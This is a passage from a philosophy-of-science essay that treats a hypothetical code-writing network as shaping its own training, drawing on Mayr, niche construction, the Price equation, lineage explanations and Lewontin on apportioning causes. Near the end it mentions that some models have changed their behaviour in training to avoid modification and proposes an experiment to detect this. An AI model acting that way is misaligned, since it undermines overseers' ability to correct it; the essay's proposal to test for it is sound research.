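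We can extend the testing example in the same way. Suppose the model saves its tests in a shared folder, where later attempts can reuse them, and the reward function charges for the time that testing takes. With an empty folder, testing loses 0.1 on balance, and with a full one it gains 0.1. If the folder fills in proportion to how often the model tests, then

D = 0.2p − 0.1

A network that starts out testing more than 50 per cent of the time now moves towards always testing, and one that starts below 50 per cent moves towards never testing. This is a case of perturbation and ecological inheritance because earlier tests, through the folder, change the value of later ones. Anyone who left the folder out of the graph would treat D as fixed and get one of the two outcomes wrong.

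So the history depends on the mechanism, but the two questions are still different. In the version without a folder, we need only p and D to calculate the rise in testing. Any mechanism that gave the same two numbers would have produced the same rise, so we can leave out the internal units. This shortcut may fail in a real network, because updating those units can also change the model's other habits, in ways that depend on how the units work. How much of the mechanism a history must include varies from case to case, as the lean version of Mayr's distinction allows.

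A causal model also helps us avoid mistakes about what training rewarded. Okasha and Otsuka (2020), in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only if we make substantive assumptions about what causes what. Suppose our model runs tests mainly when it has planned the program first, and planning is what improves its programs. Tested programs would then score higher, and testing would spread, even if the tests never led to a repair. Otsuka had warned in an earlier talk, *Integrating proximate/ultimate causation* (2013), that models which ignore such links between traits can misrepresent selection.

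Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that Okasha and Otsuka's reasoning leads to cases with hidden common causes, whose effects nobody can estimate, and that they ignore this for simplicity. Planning would be such a cause if researchers had only records of past runs, but with a network they can also intervene. They could use a sham control, letting the model run its tests but hiding the results. If tested programs still kept their whole lead of 0.2, the test results weren't causing it.

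### Is the reward function still the ultimate cause?

A designer could accept all of this and still say that the reward function is the ultimate cause. Deducting 0.3 for tests nearly eliminates testing in the network that had the habit. Under the correctness rule, even the rare tester would eventually test almost every program, so its starting habit only determines how long that takes. According to *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, Mayr similarly thought that earlier natural selection fully explained the properties of developmental processes, so they couldn't be independent causes of evolution.

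Advocates of niche construction reply that selection need not come first, and in the testing example it didn't, because the model was already running tests on 20 per cent of tasks when the reward function scored its first program. The argument from unlimited training is stronger, but real runs end. With the shared folder, even an endless run wouldn't make two networks converge if one started above 50 per cent and the other below.

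The reward function also doesn't determine which good habit will spread. Suppose that rereading a draft raises the success rate to 70 per cent, just as testing does, and that doing both raises it no further. A network would then probably end up with whichever habit it began with. The reward function explains why the network became more accurate, but we also need to know its early habits to explain why it did so by testing rather than rereading.

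Otsuka says that older accounts of evolution put one kind of cause at the centre and treat the rest as background. He sees no basis for this in the causal structure, though he allows that genes may matter more than anything else. There can still be a practical reason to put the reward function at the centre, without treating it as the ultimate cause. It is the most convenient cause to change, because designers can rewrite it in an afternoon, so anyone who wants to remove a habit may sensibly start there.

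The view that one event can be both a proximate and an ultimate cause therefore has the fewest problems, provided that "proximate" and "ultimate" describe questions about a trait at a stated time. For example, we can clearly ask why the model ran a test at update 10 and why it runs tests at update 500, even though the answer to the first question is part of the answer to the second.

### A lineage of checkpoints

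*Lineage explanations* (Calcott 2009) identifies a kind of explanation that, unlike these, describes how the mechanism itself changed. Such an explanation shows how a mechanism worked at each of a series of stages, and how minor modifications could turn each version into the next. It makes a path of change plausible without mentioning natural selection. For the horse's hoof, as Brown explains, it would list the changes in development that led step by step from three toes to one.

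Calcott used these explanations against Mayr in the 2013 exchange. As Ramsey and Aaby summarise his argument, these explanations don't fit Mayr's scheme because they concern mechanisms inside individuals, which is typical of proximate questions, but follow those mechanisms through time, which is typical of ultimate ones.

Developers often save copies of a network's parameters during training, called checkpoints, which are well suited to this kind of explanation. For the frequent tester, a lineage might look like this:

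| Updates so far | What triggers a test | What has changed | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The prompt includes an example with the correct output | – | 20% |
| 20 | The prompt includes an example or describes the correct output in words | The units respond to more kinds of text | 59% |
| 50 | Either of these, or an example in the model's own notes | The units also respond to what the model has written | 90% |
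| 500 | Any finished draft without a test result | The units no longer need an example | 99.5% |

The percentages come from the same calculation as before, and the mechanisms are invented. To check a real lineage, researchers could switch off the same units at each checkpoint. If the units that produced the habit at update 500 had no effect on testing at update 50, a new mechanism must have replaced an earlier one in between, although the rise in testing looked smooth.

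In biology, the hard part of explaining a trait is often showing that small changes could have added up to a large one. Gradient training moves a network's parameters in small steps, but a small step can sometimes cause a large change in behaviour. Widely spaced checkpoints could miss the step where this happens.

A lineage doesn't show that causation was reciprocal, because a network that trains on a fixed text has checkpoints too. Ramsey and Aaby note that many of Calcott's lineage explanations don't involve reciprocal causation. But when causation is reciprocal, the lineage fills in part of the history. By update 20, the units respond to tasks described in words, so tested programs start to appear on those tasks, and training can reinforce testing there. Lineage explanations are a reason to add a third question to Mayr's two, but not to merge his two.

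### Why the network has no percentage share

If both the network and the reward function helped to produce the habit, one might ask how much each contributed. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 1988) begins with a case where such a question makes sense. Gravity and electricity can both accelerate a particle, and separate laws give the force from each. If gravity exerts a force of 3 units and electricity exerts 1 unit in the same direction, gravity accounts for three-quarters of the acceleration.

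Richard Lewontin explained in 1974 why many biological causes can't be divided like this. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can measure their shares by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly say how much of the wall is due to each. The network and the reward function are like the second pair of men, because each update requires the network to produce programs and the reward function to score them.

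Analysis of variance, a standard method for dividing up the variation in a set of results, doesn't establish how any one network acquired its habit, because the shares it assigns depend on which networks we compare. For the four results in the first table, it attributes about a third of the variation to the starting network, a third to the reward function and a third to the interaction between them. If we replace the rare tester with a network that begins by testing on 5 per cent of tasks, then after 500 updates the new network tests on 99.4 per cent under the correctness rule and 0.9 per cent when each test reduces the reward, almost the same as the frequent tester. The reward function's share rises from about a third to nearly 100 per cent, though the frequent tester's own training hasn't changed.

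We can assign each source of training data a share of the change made by a single update. If a batch contains 12 programs by the network and 4 by another model, each program contributes separately to the gradient, and we can add up the contributions from each source. We can't divide the change over a whole run this way, because each update affects which programs the network writes next.

We can still ask how much difference a particular change would make. Under the correctness rule, lowering the initial rate of testing from 20 to 0.1 per cent lowers the final rate from 99.5 to 0.12 per cent, but lowering it only to 5 per cent makes almost no difference.

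### Is the network a co-author?

Such a network is, in a literal sense, a co-author of its own training, since it wrote every program in its training data. An author usually has some result in mind, but the calculation does not depend on what the network expects or wants. The frequent tester began with its habit because human programmers test their code. It could then influence its later parameters without foresight, as an earthworm changes the soil.

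The claim that the model intends to shape its training needs separate evidence. Researchers could tell the model that its programs will be used for training, then tell it that they won't, and compare how often it runs tests. If the rate is 20 per cent both times, there is no sign that the model is trying to steer its training. A difference would justify further study, though the wording of the two messages could also have caused it. Some models have changed their behaviour in training to avoid modification, so the possibility is worth testing.

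"Co-author" also suggests that the network shares responsibility, which doesn't follow from its influence on training. The designers chose the problems and the reward function, and they could have measured the network's habits before training began. It is clearer to say that the network supplied the programs and a habit of testing one in five of them.
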